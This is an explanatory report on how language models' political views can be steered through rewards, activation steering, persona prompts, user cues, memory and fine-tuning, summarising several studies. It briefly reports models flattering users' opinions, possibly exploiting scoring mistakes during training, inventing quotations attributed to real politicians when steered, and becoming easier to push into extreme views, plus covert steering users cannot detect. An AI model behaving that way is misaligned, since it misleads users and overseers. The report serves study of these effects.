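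An explicit reward can also reveal a bias that nobody chose. Gemma's starting weights gave a positive value to sycophancy, meaning answers that shift towards the user's stated opinion, although the constitution discourages it. This would have been hard to find in a reward with a single opaque score.

It is less clear how well the method would work in a developer's usual training. Gaebler and colleagues chose answers from a fixed pool and then fine-tuned on them. In reinforcement learning, a model produces new answers as it trains and may find ones that exploit mistakes in the scoring. They leave open whether β would remain as predictable under those conditions.

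Developers are best placed to use this method because they already train models on rewards. Anyone with an open-weight model could also use it, but would need the criteria, a scoring model, and enough compute to score every candidate on every criterion before training starts. β can take any value, but each value requires its own training run. The method can be undone in the same way as other fine-tuning. Setting β to zero and training again produces a model trained on the old reward, which still differs from the untrained original.

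### Adding a direction to the activations

Activation steering changes neither the prompt nor the weights. As the model produces each fragment of text, software running alongside it adds a fixed list of numbers to its activations at one or more layers:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at a layer (4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B), v is a direction given by a list of the same length, and α sets how far to push h along v. If v points from liberal to conservative, a positive α should make the text more conservative and a negative α should make it more liberal.

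Suppose an activation has only two numbers, with h = (2, 1), v = (0.6, 0.8) and α = 5. Then h′ = (2 + 3, 1 + 4) = (5, 5). Multiplying an activation's numbers by the matching numbers in v and adding the results gives how far the activation lies along v. This is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2 for h and 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7 for h′, so the activation has moved along v by 5, which is α.

Researchers find v by running texts with known political labels through the model and recording its activations. The simplest method is to average the activations for each side and subtract one average from the other. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) did this with 1,280 liberal and 1,280 conservative samples, and the resulting vector steered models' answers in several languages.

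Another approach is to train a probe, a simple classifier that predicts the label from the activations. The probe learns a weight for each activation, and those weights form the direction. A third approach takes pairs of opposing statements and finds the direction along which their activations differ most. Hu, Yang and colleagues warn in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models* that a single left–right axis can mix up different concepts, so they learn several political dimensions instead.

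Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, found a direction using little more than politicians' names. They asked three models with 7 billion weights each for a statement by each of 552 American politicians in office between 2019 and 2021. They then trained probes on the models' attention heads, the components that combine information from earlier words, to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score. Political scientists calculate this score from votes in Congress, and it runs from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative).

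For politicians left out of the probes' training, the combined predictions from the 32 best attention heads in Llama 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the real scores. The same probes, with no further training, also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with a correlation of 0.80. This suggests that the models have a more general representation of left and right, rather than just memorised scores for politicians from the web.

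Steering with these probes was less precise. Kim and colleagues generated 1,134 statements on nine issues, with α between −30 and 30. The correlation between α and the slant of the text was 0.61 for Llama 2, 0.40 for Mistral and 0.38 for Vicuna. α therefore accounted for about 37% of the variation in slant for Llama 2 and about 15% for the other two (the squared correlations). Steering shifted the slant as intended on average, but a single statement could easily miss the intended slant. When α went beyond 30 in either direction, the text became incoherent or incomplete.

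### The partisan direction in Llama 3.1 8B

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used politicians' writing to look for a direction in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The data were 190,491 tweets by members of Congress, each labeled with the member's party. Tam trained a probe at each of the model's 32 layers and measured its AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random Republican tweet as more Republican than a random Democratic one (0.5 is chance).

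The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first five layers, passed 0.92 at layer 14, and stayed above that from then on. Tam chose to intervene at layer 18, where the direction was already stable and enough layers remained for a change to affect the text. The AUC at that layer was 0.945, or 0.935 on tweets held out from the probe's training. Finding v by subtracting the two parties' averages gave an AUC of only 0.715, so the choice of method matters a lot.

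The two parties' average scores were 1.94 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), a very large gap. This measures how well the direction separates tweets, not how strongly steering changes what the model writes.

Tam tested steering by shifting the model's activations left or right by 15–30% of their overall size while it completed 150 sentence openings. After "Medicare for All would", the model produced a promise of health insurance for every American when steered left and the phrase "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. Steering also changed its answers to some questions with no obvious politics. Asked where in the United States to move, the model recommended Austin and Portland when steered left, and Oklahoma City and Omaha when steered right. Its advice on cars did not change.

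Some completions expressed the opposite of the intended viewpoint. Adding seats to the Supreme Court has been a Democratic proposal, yet steering the model left produced a warning that this would be a "grave threat" to democracy, and steering it right produced a defence of its legality. *The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026), a follow-up, confirms that steering sometimes had the opposite of the expected effect. The first paper describes patterns and gives examples but no success rate, so it is hard to say how reliable the method is.

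Steering also led the model to invent evidence. Even the weakest rightward steering on Medicare for All produced a made-up quotation attributed to a real Republican congressman. Tam considers this more serious than a change of stance, because the speakers are real and the words fit their politics. Steering may not be the only cause, because the model also invented a newspaper byline for a real commentator when Tam removed the partisan component. Openings that read like the start of a news article may encourage such inventions on their own.

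The follow-up paper compares the model with its base version, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. Tam also pushed both versions along narrower directions, each linked to one kind of content, such as attacks on President Biden. The base model's text changed to match, but the instruction-tuned model kept giving balanced descriptions. Tam concludes that the later training cut the link between the model's partisan knowledge and its output. The training seems to have only weakened that link, because the broad direction did change the instruction-tuned model's text in the first paper. At equal strength, the narrow pushes also moved the model's partisan score much less, by at most 1.46 compared with 12.00 for the broad direction.

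Both of Tam's papers study Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and Tam notes that larger or newer models may spread partisanship over several layers or be harder to steer. Other groups have found political directions in other models, so Llama 3.1 8B is unlikely to be a special case. Evidence that these directions can steer a model still comes mainly from small open-weight models, because outsiders cannot access the activations of Claude, Gemini or ChatGPT, although the companies that run those models could steer them.

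Tam's final procedure for finding a direction used a little over 50 hours on one high-end graphics card, much of it for analyses that steering doesn't require. Developing the procedure took more than 1,000 hours. Once v has been found, applying it takes almost no extra computation. The operator can set α to any value, change it in the middle of an answer, or return it to zero to get the original model back. However, α values aren't directly comparable across studies, because Kim and colleagues scaled α by how much each head's activations normally vary, while Tam scaled it by the activations' overall size. The same α may also have a different effect once a persona is in the prompt, since Kozlowski and colleagues found that personas change how the axes relate to one another.

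### What a user could notice

A user can sometimes get a model to reveal its system prompt, which contains the persona. The other methods leave no text to find. With an open-weight model, an expert could detect retraining by comparing the weights in use with those the developer published, but this check would miss steering, which doesn't change the weights. Kim and colleagues warn that companies could use steering to deliver deliberately biased output without public discussion. For most people, the only practical test is to ask another copy of the model the same questions and compare the answers.

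| Method | What changes | Who can do it | Cost | How finely | How to undo it | Could a user notice? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Persona prompt | The text the model reads | Operators, and users within limits | A few extra words per request | In words, with no fixed scale | Delete the prompt | Sometimes, if the model reveals the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or an adapter | Anyone with an open-weight model; customers of fine-tuning services | Dozens to thousands of examples, plus training | By choice of examples; one run per position | Detach the adapter or reload the original | Only by comparing answers |
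| Changed reward | The weights, through the answers selected for training | Developers; others with an open-weight model and a scoring model | Scoring many answers, plus training | By a number; one run per value | Reload the original | Only by comparing answers |
| Activation steering | The activations during writing | Whoever runs the model and can reach its activations | Hours of computing to find v, then almost nothing | By a number, at any moment | Set α to zero | Only by comparing answers, or if a strong push garbles the text |

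## How far do current models move when given a political persona?

A persona prompt needs no access to weights or activations, so outsiders can test it even on closed models. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested persona prompts in May 2026 on seven commercial models: GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek-Chat v3.1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3.6 Max Preview. They wanted to measure steerability, meaning how far, in which directions and how reliably a model's answers move when someone conditions it. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models.

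The researchers wrote twelve personas of 70 to 250 words each, covering four directions (economic left, economic right, socially libertarian and socially authoritarian) at three strengths, from moderate to extreme. The most extreme left-wing persona, for example, regards all wealth as theft. A thirteenth condition, the baseline, had no persona. Each of the seven models answered 70 political questions ten times under every condition, which gives 7 × 13 × 70 × 10 = 63,700 answers.

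The models had to choose one of five labels, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". Their answers placed them on several axes from 0 to 100, and most of the analysis uses two of these. On the economic axis, 100 is the far left and 0 the far right. On the society axis, 100 is the most progressive and 0 the most traditional.

### How much the persona explained

The persona accounted for about 88% of the variance (the spread in scores) on the economic axis and 93% on the society axis. The choice of model accounted for 2.5% and 0.7%. Another 8% and 5% came from the interaction between the two, meaning that the same persona affected models differently.

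The high shares for the persona are partly a result of the experiment's design. The personas range from revolutionary socialist to hardline free-marketeer, so the scores will spread widely if the models follow them at all. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they argue that the low share for the models is a real finding, because that share would have been higher if a model had resisted the personas.

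That argument is weaker than it looks because the shares have to add up to 100%, so choosing more extreme personas shrinks the models' share even if the models differ as much as before. Suppose differences between models have a variance of 25, differences between personas have a variance of 900, and nothing else matters. The models' share is then 2.7% (25/925). If the personas were half as far apart, their variance would be 225 and the models' share would be 10% (25/250). A model that ignored every persona would also show up mostly in the interaction between model and persona, because its average position could still be close to the other models' averages.

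Sakhawat and colleagues got the opposite result by keeping the persona fixed and varying the questionnaire. In their audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. The two findings are compatible because models have stable differences when nobody conditions them, but those differences are small compared with how far a strong persona can move them.

The movement came from the personas' content, not just from having a long prompt. A 228-word persona with no political content moved DeepSeek by 3.9 points, compared with an average of 37.8 for the four most extreme political personas.

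### Further to the right, closer to the left

Bućan and colleagues measure movement in three ways. Displacement is the distance between a model's position with a persona and its baseline position. If the model moves from (e₀, s₀) to (e, s) on the economic and society axes, its displacement is

√((e − e₀)² + (s − s₀)²)

Dispersion is the model's average displacement across the twelve personas. Proximity is the distance remaining between the model and the end of the axis that the persona points towards, so a lower number means the model gets closer.

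Dispersion ranged from 24.0 for DeepSeek to 33.3 for Kimi and Qwen, with GPT-5 at 31.4, Claude at 29.2, Grok at 28.8 and Gemini at 26.5. The margins of error overlap, so the exact order means little. Some of the movement is also a shift away from neutral answers. Without a persona, Qwen chose the neutral answer 81.6% of the time and Gemini 6.4%.

Displacement (how far a persona moves a model) and proximity (how close the model ends up to the persona's target) can give opposite impressions when the model doesn't start in the middle. Suppose a model's baseline is 65 on an economic axis that runs from 0 (right) to 100 (left). A left-wing persona moves it to 95, and a right-wing persona moves it to 10. The right-wing persona moves the model further, by 55 points rather than 30, but the model ends up closer to the left-wing target, 5 points away rather than 10. As a share of the distance available,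 the two movements are almost the same, at 86% (30 of 35 points) for the left-wing persona and 85% (55 of 65) for the right-wing one.

The real models started in much the same place. All seven were on the progressive half of the society axis, and all except Grok were on the left half of the economic axis. The table shows the averages for the four most extreme personas.

| Persona | Displacement | Distance from target |
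| --- | --- | --- |
| Economic left | 37.76 | 7.85 |
| Economic right | 51.97 | 11.48 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.50 | 27.27 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.30 | 17.09 |

On economics, as in the example, the models moved further towards the right-wing target but ended closer to the left-wing one. The average end points were 100 − 7.85 − 11.48 = 80.67 points apart on the economic axis, but the two displacements add up to 89.73. Displacement includes movement on both axes, so the economic personas must have shifted the models' social views as well.

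Bućan and colleagues attribute the models' apparent readiness to move right to the greater room they have to move in that direction. That fits the economic results, but it does not explain the social ones, where the authoritarian persona moved models further than the libertarian persona did and also got them closer to its target. On a separate axis for views about government, running from authority (0) to liberty (100), the average baseline was about 56. The authoritarian persona moved models 49.9 of a possible 56 points (89%), while the libertarian persona moved them 29.3 of a possible 44 (67%). The models may play authoritarians more readily, or the authoritarian text may have been more forceful. The experiment used only one text per persona, so it cannot separate these explanations.

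### Saturation, refusals and shared shifts

Making a persona more extreme eventually stops moving the model further, an effect called saturation. On the economic axis, five of the seven models were less left-wing under the most extreme left-wing persona than under the middle one. Neutral answers fell from 37.9% at baseline to 1.9% under the extreme persona, so a shift toward neutral answers doesn't explain this result.

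One possible cause is that safety training holds models back from extreme positions. The questionnaire could also produce the pattern. A revolutionary who wants to abolish markets might reject a proposal to regulate them, and so score as less left-wing on a scale that counts regulation as left-wing. Bućan and colleagues don't claim to know the cause, but they think the pattern counts against the idea that models give users whatever they ask for, since such a model would keep moving as the persona got stronger.

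Refusals were rare. When the researchers explicitly allowed DeepSeek to refuse, it did so on 5 of 420 questions. They didn't run this check on any other model, so the instruction to choose a label may have suppressed refusals in the others.

The models also tended to change their answers to the same questions. For each of 70 questions, Bućan and colleagues subtracted a model's baseline score from its score with a persona, then correlated these shifts between every pair of models. The average correlation was between 0.66 and 0.81 for the extreme personas, whereas correlations between randomly shuffled shifts rarely exceeded 0.05. Under the authoritarian persona, all seven models moved in the same direction on about three quarters of the questions.

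Some of this is expected, because the models all read the same text and had similar baselines. An authoritarian persona should change answers about police powers more than answers about tariffs in any model. With moderate personas, which leave more to the model's discretion, the correlations were only 0.34 to 0.46. The models' training data and methods may also overlap, but the answers alone are not enough to establish that.

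### Unusual combinations of views

Each of the twelve personas specified a position on one axis. In a smaller follow-up, Bućan and colleagues asked for two positions at once, such as left-wing economics with traditional social values. They measured the area enclosed by a model's four average positions as a share of the economic–society square.

Grok covered 32.9% of the square, Qwen 32.5%, Kimi 25.7% and GPT-5 23.2%. Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek covered only 10.6% to 12.7%. Claude had moved about as far as Grok under the simple personas, so a model that follows "be right-wing" well may still follow more specific requests poorly.

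All seven models came closer to the familiar combinations (left-wing and progressive, right-wing and traditional) than to the unfamiliar ones. They also added views that the persona didn't specify. For example, an authoritarian right-wing persona that specified only views on economics and government moved every model into the traditional half of the society axis. OpinionGPT's adapters filled in missing traits in a similar way. The questionnaire may exaggerate the effect, though, because many of its questions count towards more than one axis, so no set of answers can reach some corners.

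### Do larger models move further?

Companies rarely publish the size of their commercial models, so Bućan and colleagues could not test whether size matters. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) tested eight open-weight models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used the Political Compass, whose 62 statements cover an economic axis and a social axis that runs from libertarian to authoritarian. For each persona, they sampled 300 combinations of language, wording, answer format and other details.

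One of their measures is the share of statements on which a model's most likely answer points towards the persona's position. A model that ignored the content would score 50%. The table gives Gemma's results, with the economic share first and the social share second.

| Persona | 1 billion | 4 billion | 12 billion | 27 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Libertarian left | 50% / 50% | 57% / 63% | 78% / 89% | 84% / 94% |
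| Libertarian right | 50% / 50% | 53% / 56% | 81% / 68% | 85% / 70% |
| Authoritarian left | 50% / 50% | 58% / 48% | 84% / 47% | 89% / 53% |
| Authoritarian right | 50% / 50% | 50% / 53% | 74% / 76% | 77% / 81% |

The smallest Gemma scored at chance everywhere. Its overall position was near the centre of the compass, so readers of an audit that reported only that position might have thought it moderate, when it was barely responding to the statements. Larger models followed the personas much better. They also moved further with a detailed description than with a short label, while models below 8 billion parameters moved about as far with either.

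The 12-billion-parameter Gemma shows the geometric effect on a single axis, which runs from −10 (left) to 10 (right). Its baseline score was −2.73. It scored −7.42 as a Marxist and 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire, so it moved 4.69 points left and 9.67 points right. Yet it ended at similar distances from the two ends of the axis, 2.58 points from the left and 3.06 from the right.

Even the larger models gave the authoritarian-left persona left-wing economic views but no consistent authoritarian ones. For example, Gemma rejected "an eye for an eye" and argued for rehabilitation, which is a coherent socialist answer but counts as libertarian. The models almost never explicitly refused, so refusals don't explain this result. The Political Compass may partly explain it, because the test also includes questions about religion and sex, and a committed communist has no particular reason to agree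 that sex outside marriage is immoral.

An earlier experiment with far more personas found a similar effect of model size. In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) gave seven open-weight models 200,000 descriptions of invented people, including details such as their work and interests. With no political label added, the answers covered 14–35% of the political compass for models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and up to 49% for models with at least 70 billion.

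Adding a right-wing authoritarian label then moved every model as intended. A left-wing libertarian label moved the largest models as intended, but it moved three of the four small models to the right on economics. Starting left of centre can explain why a model moves only slightly left, but not why it moves right, so the small models seem to have misapplied the label.

### The objection to questionnaires

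All of these experiments force a model to choose from a short list of answers, which few real users do. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how much this can distort the results. In January 2024, the researchers gave the Political Compass to ten models without forcing them to choose an answer. Four models never gave a valid answer, and another gave only one. In most of the invalid answers, the model said that an AI has no personal opinions, and in many it gave arguments for both sides.

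When Röttger and colleagues forced a choice, small changes in wording affected the answers. GPT-3.5 moved from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes when the prompt told it to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement. That shift is larger than the gap the Political Compass website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. Röttger and colleagues recommend testing models the way people use them and making claims only about that use.

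Bućan and colleagues reply that they measure movement within one questionnaire and make no claim about a model's true position. This answers part of the objection, because an error that the wording adds equally to the baseline and persona scores disappears when one is subtracted from the other. The movement is also larger than the instability Röttger and colleagues found. GPT-3.5 shifted by about 3 points on axes 20 points long, equivalent to 15 points on the scale Bućan and colleagues use. The extreme personas moved models by 25 to 52 points on that scale.

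Debevc and colleagues provide better support because they deliberately varied the wording. Changing the language often moved a model by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while Gemma's Marxist and laissez-faire personas were more than 14 points apart.

The reply does not cover errors that affect the baseline and the persona differently. In conversation, a model might give balanced answers both with and without a persona, but lean slightly to one side with the persona. Forcing it to pick a label could turn that slight lean into a full change of position. Bućan and colleagues accept that their format may exaggerate steerability in this way. The figures are therefore good evidence that models move, of the directions they move in, and of roughly how they compare, but they probably overstate how far an ordinary written answer would move.

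### Cues from the user

A persona sets whom the model speaks as, but models also respond to cues about whom they are speaking to, and these cues can shift their answers without anyone choosing a slant. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of this called POLI-SHIFT, which covers ten disputed topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. The researchers ran it on seven open-weight and three closed models.

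They varied three things:

- **Terms.** Two versions of a question differed only in loaded words, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants".
- **Premises.** A question mentioned, for instance, either immigrants' contribution to economic growth or the pressure they put on public services.
- **The user.** A short biography gave the user's political ideology, race, gender, age and education, and the question stayed the same.

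On a five-point scale, changing the terms moved the average answer by 0.74 points, and changing the premise moved it by 1.14. The premise effect is harder to interpret, because a model that responds to a different argument may just be answering the question it received. Changing the terms reversed which side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for the open-weight models and 4.2% for the closed ones. On multiple-choice questions, nearly all the closed models' reversals came from GPT-6 Luna, which reversed 20.9% of the time. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed at most 0.9% of the time.

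POLI-SHIFT also partly answers the objection to questionnaires, because the terms and premises affected the models' free text as well. Compared with the questionnaire results, the effect of the terms in free text was smaller for nine of the ten models, while the effect of the premises was larger for eight. Three of the ten models also scored the free text, and the reversal rate for the open-weight models ranged from 7.8% to 20.5% depending on the scorer. The scores from all three still showed movement in the expected direction.

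A user's stated ideology changed the models' answers much more than the other biographical details did. The gap between answers to liberal and conservative users was 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna, and between 0.83 and 1.48 for the open-weight models in this part of the test. Race, gender, age and education had small and inconsistent effects. So the models mostly either did not infer a user's politics from demographics or did not adjust their answers to match.

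These gaps are 15–37% of the scale, while Bućan and colleagues' extreme economic personas put models about 81% of the scale apart. The studies used different models and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it makes sense that telling a model to speak as a conservative has more effect than telling it that the user is one. Refusals were more common here than in the persona audit. Claude Haiku 5.5 initially refused 17.9% of the prompts with biographies, and Gemini gave usable answers to only 59% even after retries, failing more often when the user was conservative.

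### ChatGPT with memory on and off

Real users seldom give a chatbot their political biography, but it may retain information from earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project, 2026) tested the effect of this memory just before the US midterm elections. Between October 31 and November 3, 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine let a browser extension submit election questions through their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates' positions, the administration's record, local election news, and whom to vote for.

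For each account, ChatGPT answered each question twice with memory on and twice with it off. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 scored the slant of each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), and were not told which answers had used memory. The repeats were necessary because ChatGPT's answers vary even when the memory setting stays the same. If answers with different settings differ by 0.6 points on average, and answers with the same setting differ by 0.5, only the remaining 0.1 can be due to memory.

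By this calculation, memory changed the slant by 0.12 standard deviations, or roughly 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. On average, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. If answers to Democrats and Republicans both moved by that much, memory would push them apart by about 0.17 points, or 3% of the scale. That is far less than in POLI-SHIFT, perhaps because most people's chat histories reveal little about their politics. Turning memory off also doesn't remove all information about the user, since ChatGPT often still has access to their name and approximate location.

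ChatGPT almost never told people how to vote. The scoring models found outright recommendations in 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. Sources and tone were much the same with memory on or off, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasised. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026) also quotes the audit's findings that answers with memory were 3% shorter and cited government websites slightly less often.

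The average change was small, but some answers changed a lot. A Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy got an answer scored 0 with memory off. With memory on, the answer scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate. For an Ohio Republican concerned about prescription drug costs, turning memory on moved the score from −1.5 to 0, which made the answer more balanced while also moving it towards the user's party. The Algorithms+Elections Project describes its results as preliminary and plans further audits.

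## Does a viewpoint trained on one subject spread to others?

A persona prompt can change views that it doesn't mention, as when an authoritarian right-wing persona made models socially traditional. Fine-tuning on one subject can also change a model's views on others. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) trained GPT-3.5 and a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on about 1,000 questions and answers on one political topic, such as race, with every answer leaning the same way. They removed training questions that overlapped with five other topics, then tested the models on those five.

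GPT-4 labelled each answer left, right or neutral, and the bias score was

S = share of right-leaning answers − share of left-leaning answers

S runs from −1 to +1, so training can shift it by at most 2. Before training, 56.5% of GPT-3.5's answers about science leaned left and 4.8% leaned right, so S was −0.517. After right-leaning training on race, 6.0% leaned left and 40.5% leaned right, so S was +0.345. On the economy, the same training moved S from −0.779 to +0.842.

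Small amounts of data were often enough to shift a model's answers on other subjects. Training Llama 2 on 100 right-leaning examples about gender and sexuality clearly shifted its answers on race and the economy, though not on immigration. When Chen and colleagues mixed a set of 1,000 examples with about 50 times as much general-purpose data, the set still had a substantial effect.

GPT-4's labels agreed well with those of three human annotators. But the test prompt told the models to give an answer with a distinct political ideology, so S mostly measures which side a model takes when told to take one. The training answers were also openly political, so it is not very surprising that they produced a political model.

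### Training on economics alone

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, used much milder data. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, on 200 technical questions about economics, such as what a government should tax. They trained one version (Econ-Right) on answers from right-leaning economics, another (Econ-Left) on answers from left-leaning economics, and a third (Econ-Balanced) on textbook answers that weigh both. All the answers are in dry academic prose, and an economist could defend any of them. Econ-Balanced is the control. If it changes in the same way as Econ-Right, the right-wing slant probably didn't cause the change.

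Their first measure, breadth, is the range of unrelated subjects on which the model's answers shift. GPT-4.1 acts as a judge and scores each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). The shift on a question is

Δ = average score after fine-tuning − average score before

The shift for a subject is the average Δ over all the questions on it. On criminal justice, for example, the original model scored about 0.65 and Econ-Right about 0.33, a shift of −0.32.

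| Subject | Econ-Right | Econ-Left | Econ-Balanced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criminal justice | −0.32 | +0.20 | −0.11 |
| Environment and nature | −0.25 | +0.17 | −0.10 |
| Health and medicine | −0.17 | +0.23 | −0.05 |
| Cultural taste | −0.13 | +0.20 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten ideological subjects | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| Consumer preferences | −0.18 | +0.16 | −0.01 |
| Hobbies and games (should not move) | −0.02 | +0.05 | 0.00 |

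On new economics questions, the shifts were −0.26 for Econ-Right and +0.24 for Econ-Left, so about four fifths of the effect carried over to subjects not in the training data.

The training even changed some choices between literal directions. The original model picked starboard over port 47% of the time, and Econ-Right did so 58% of the time. Choices between east and west did not change. Econ-Right seems to have linked answers about taxes and regulation to the word "right". Graham and colleagues think this may be a shallow association between words.

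### Training compared with a few examples

The second measure, amplification, is how much further fine-tuning moves a model than prompting does. Graham and colleagues put five of the training examples into the original model's system prompt and told it to keep the same perspective on all topics.

On economics, the prompt had most of the effect that training did. On the ten other subjects, left-leaning examples in a prompt moved the average by +0.15, compared with about +0.20 for training, while right-leaning examples moved it by only −0.01, compared with about −0.20. GPT-4.1 leans left by default, which may be why five left-leaning examples were enough to produce left-leaning answers on the other subjects.

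Graham and colleagues suggest putting a few examples in a prompt as a quick way to preview the effect of training. For right-leaning data, this preview would have been misleading. On criminal justice, the prompt moved the model 0.11 to the left, while training moved it 0.31 to the right. The comparison is uneven because the prompt held five examples, while training went through 200 examples four times. Training's larger effect may come partly from the number of examples, and putting all 200 in the prompt could test this.

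### A learned ideology or a loss of restraint?

Graham and colleagues also wrote two sets of 85 questions meant to draw out extreme views. The right-wing set covers subjects such as race science and antisemitism, and the left-wing set covers revolutionary violence and the denial of communist atrocities. Answers are scored from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme). They also tested a second version of each economics model, trained on the same arguments rewritten in an ordinary chatbot's tone.

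| Model | Right-wing test | Left-wing test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original GPT-4.1 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Econ-Right, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Econ-Balanced, academic tone | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Econ-Left, academic tone | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Econ-Right, chatbot tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Econ-Balanced, chatbot tone | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Econ-Left, chatbot tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |

In the academic tone, Econ-Right's score rose as much on the left-wing test as on the right-wing one. A right-wing ideology can't explain this, since believing in free markets is no reason to become more favorable to violent revolution. Econ-Balanced, which hadn't learned a right-wing slant, also scored as high as Econ-Right on the right-wing test.

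The chatbot-tone models look much more like models that have learned an ideology than the academic-tone models do. Econ-Right's score rose mainly on the right-wing test, and Econ-Left's only on the left-wing test. The arguments were the same in both tones, so the academic tone probably caused much of the rise on the opposite side's test. A model that has learned to discuss everything like a textbook may discuss a hateful theory the same way, without objecting to it.

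The scoring makes this effect look worse. The judge is instructed to score how strongly the model resists extreme content, and extremity is 1 minus that score. A neutral or evasive answer gets an extremity of 0.4 to 0.6 even if it endorses nothing. An answer that gives "both sides" of a bigoted premise gets 0.6 to 0.8, which is a particular problem for Econ-Balanced because it was trained to weigh both sides.

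The models did not lose their restraint in general, either. In another test, users described dangerous delusions or plans, such as reducing their insulin. The original model scored 0.74 for pushing back, while Econ-Right and Econ-Left both scored 0.82 (higher is safer).

Graham and colleagues later reran the right-wing test with five answers per question. The extremity scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 for Econ-Balanced (the control) and 0.40 for Econ-Right. The control's increase of 0.15 is a little over half of Econ-Right's increase of 0.26. The remaining 0.11 probably comes from the right-wing slant, but the exact split is uncertain because Econ-Right's own score differed by 0.12 between the two runs. The researchers did not rerun the left-wing test.

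### Leading questions and model judges

Many of the extreme-views questions were leading, and some requested an extreme argument, such as an essay calling liberal democracy a facade. Writing such an argument on request is weak evidence of an ideology. The original model was asked the same questions, so the increases show that training made the models easier to push into extreme answers, but not how often an ordinary user would see such answers. But some answers were extreme without much pushing. When asked simply what it thought of Asian people, Econ-Right attributed differences between ethnic groups partly to heritable traits.

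The breadth results are better evidence of a learned ideology because most of those questions were not about conventional politics. However, they rely on GPT-4.1's scores of its own fine-tuned versions. When three other models rescored the same answers, the shifts correlated at 0.98 to 0.99 with the original ones but differed in size. The average shifts were −0.14 for Econ-Right and +0.24 for Econ-Left with GPT-4o as the judge, and −0.21 and +0.15 with Claude Sonnet 5, so the apparent symmetry between left and right depends on the judge. Only GPT-4.1 scored the answers for extremity.

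In a further test that needed no judge, the models chose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-leaning answer 70% of the time, Econ-Right 42%, Econ-Balanced 59% and Econ-Left 86%. Initially, the right-leaning answer was always listed first, which exaggerated the result because Econ-Right tended to pick the first answer. Using both orders reduced its measured rightward shift from 38 to 27 percentage points.

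The control, Econ-Balanced, did not always score between the other two models. On the economic axis of the Political Compass, where −10 is furthest left, it scored −3.50, slightly further right than Econ-Right at −4.00. The original model scored −8.38, so both kinds of training moved it right.

### Music, food and workplace advice

The effect also appeared with subjects further from politics, such as music. Music-Right was trained on 100 short answers favoring country music, and Music-Left on answers favoring pop, indie and hip-hop. Music-Right scored 0.65 on the right-wing extremity test and 0.30 on the left-wing one. On the Wahl-O-Mat, a German government quiz that matches voters to parties, its answers most closely matched the AfD, the party furthest to the right in parliament, while the original model's most closely matched the Greens. Without a balanced music model for comparison, it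 is unclear how much of this change came from the slant of the training answers.

Training on sports preferences gave a different result. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B to favour teams from the American South and another to favour teams from coastal states. The political views of both copies changed in similar ways, with no clear partisan direction, although Terry had expected the Southern copy to become more conservative and the coastal one more liberal. For example, both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1 out of 9 and for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0.

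Terry suggests that the models may simply have learned to express opinions, or become less coherent. The form of the training data may also explain the difference from Music-Right. The music answers included remarks about "real" instruments and filthy lyrics, which reveal more about the speaker than a team's name given without reasons.

Training on advice written for a real business purpose had a similar effect to training on the economics answers. Graham and colleagues trained a model on 50 workplace answers that emphasized diversity and inclusion. On average, it shifted left 90% as far as Econ-Left did. Its extremity score rose to 0.33 on the left-wing test and fell slightly to 0.07 on the right-wing test.

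The food safety experiment compared accurate answers in a scientific tone, accurate answers in the tone of a wellness magazine, and false answers. The wellness tone alone reduced the score for pushing back on dangerous delusions from 0.74 to 0.58, and the false answers reduced it to 0.10.

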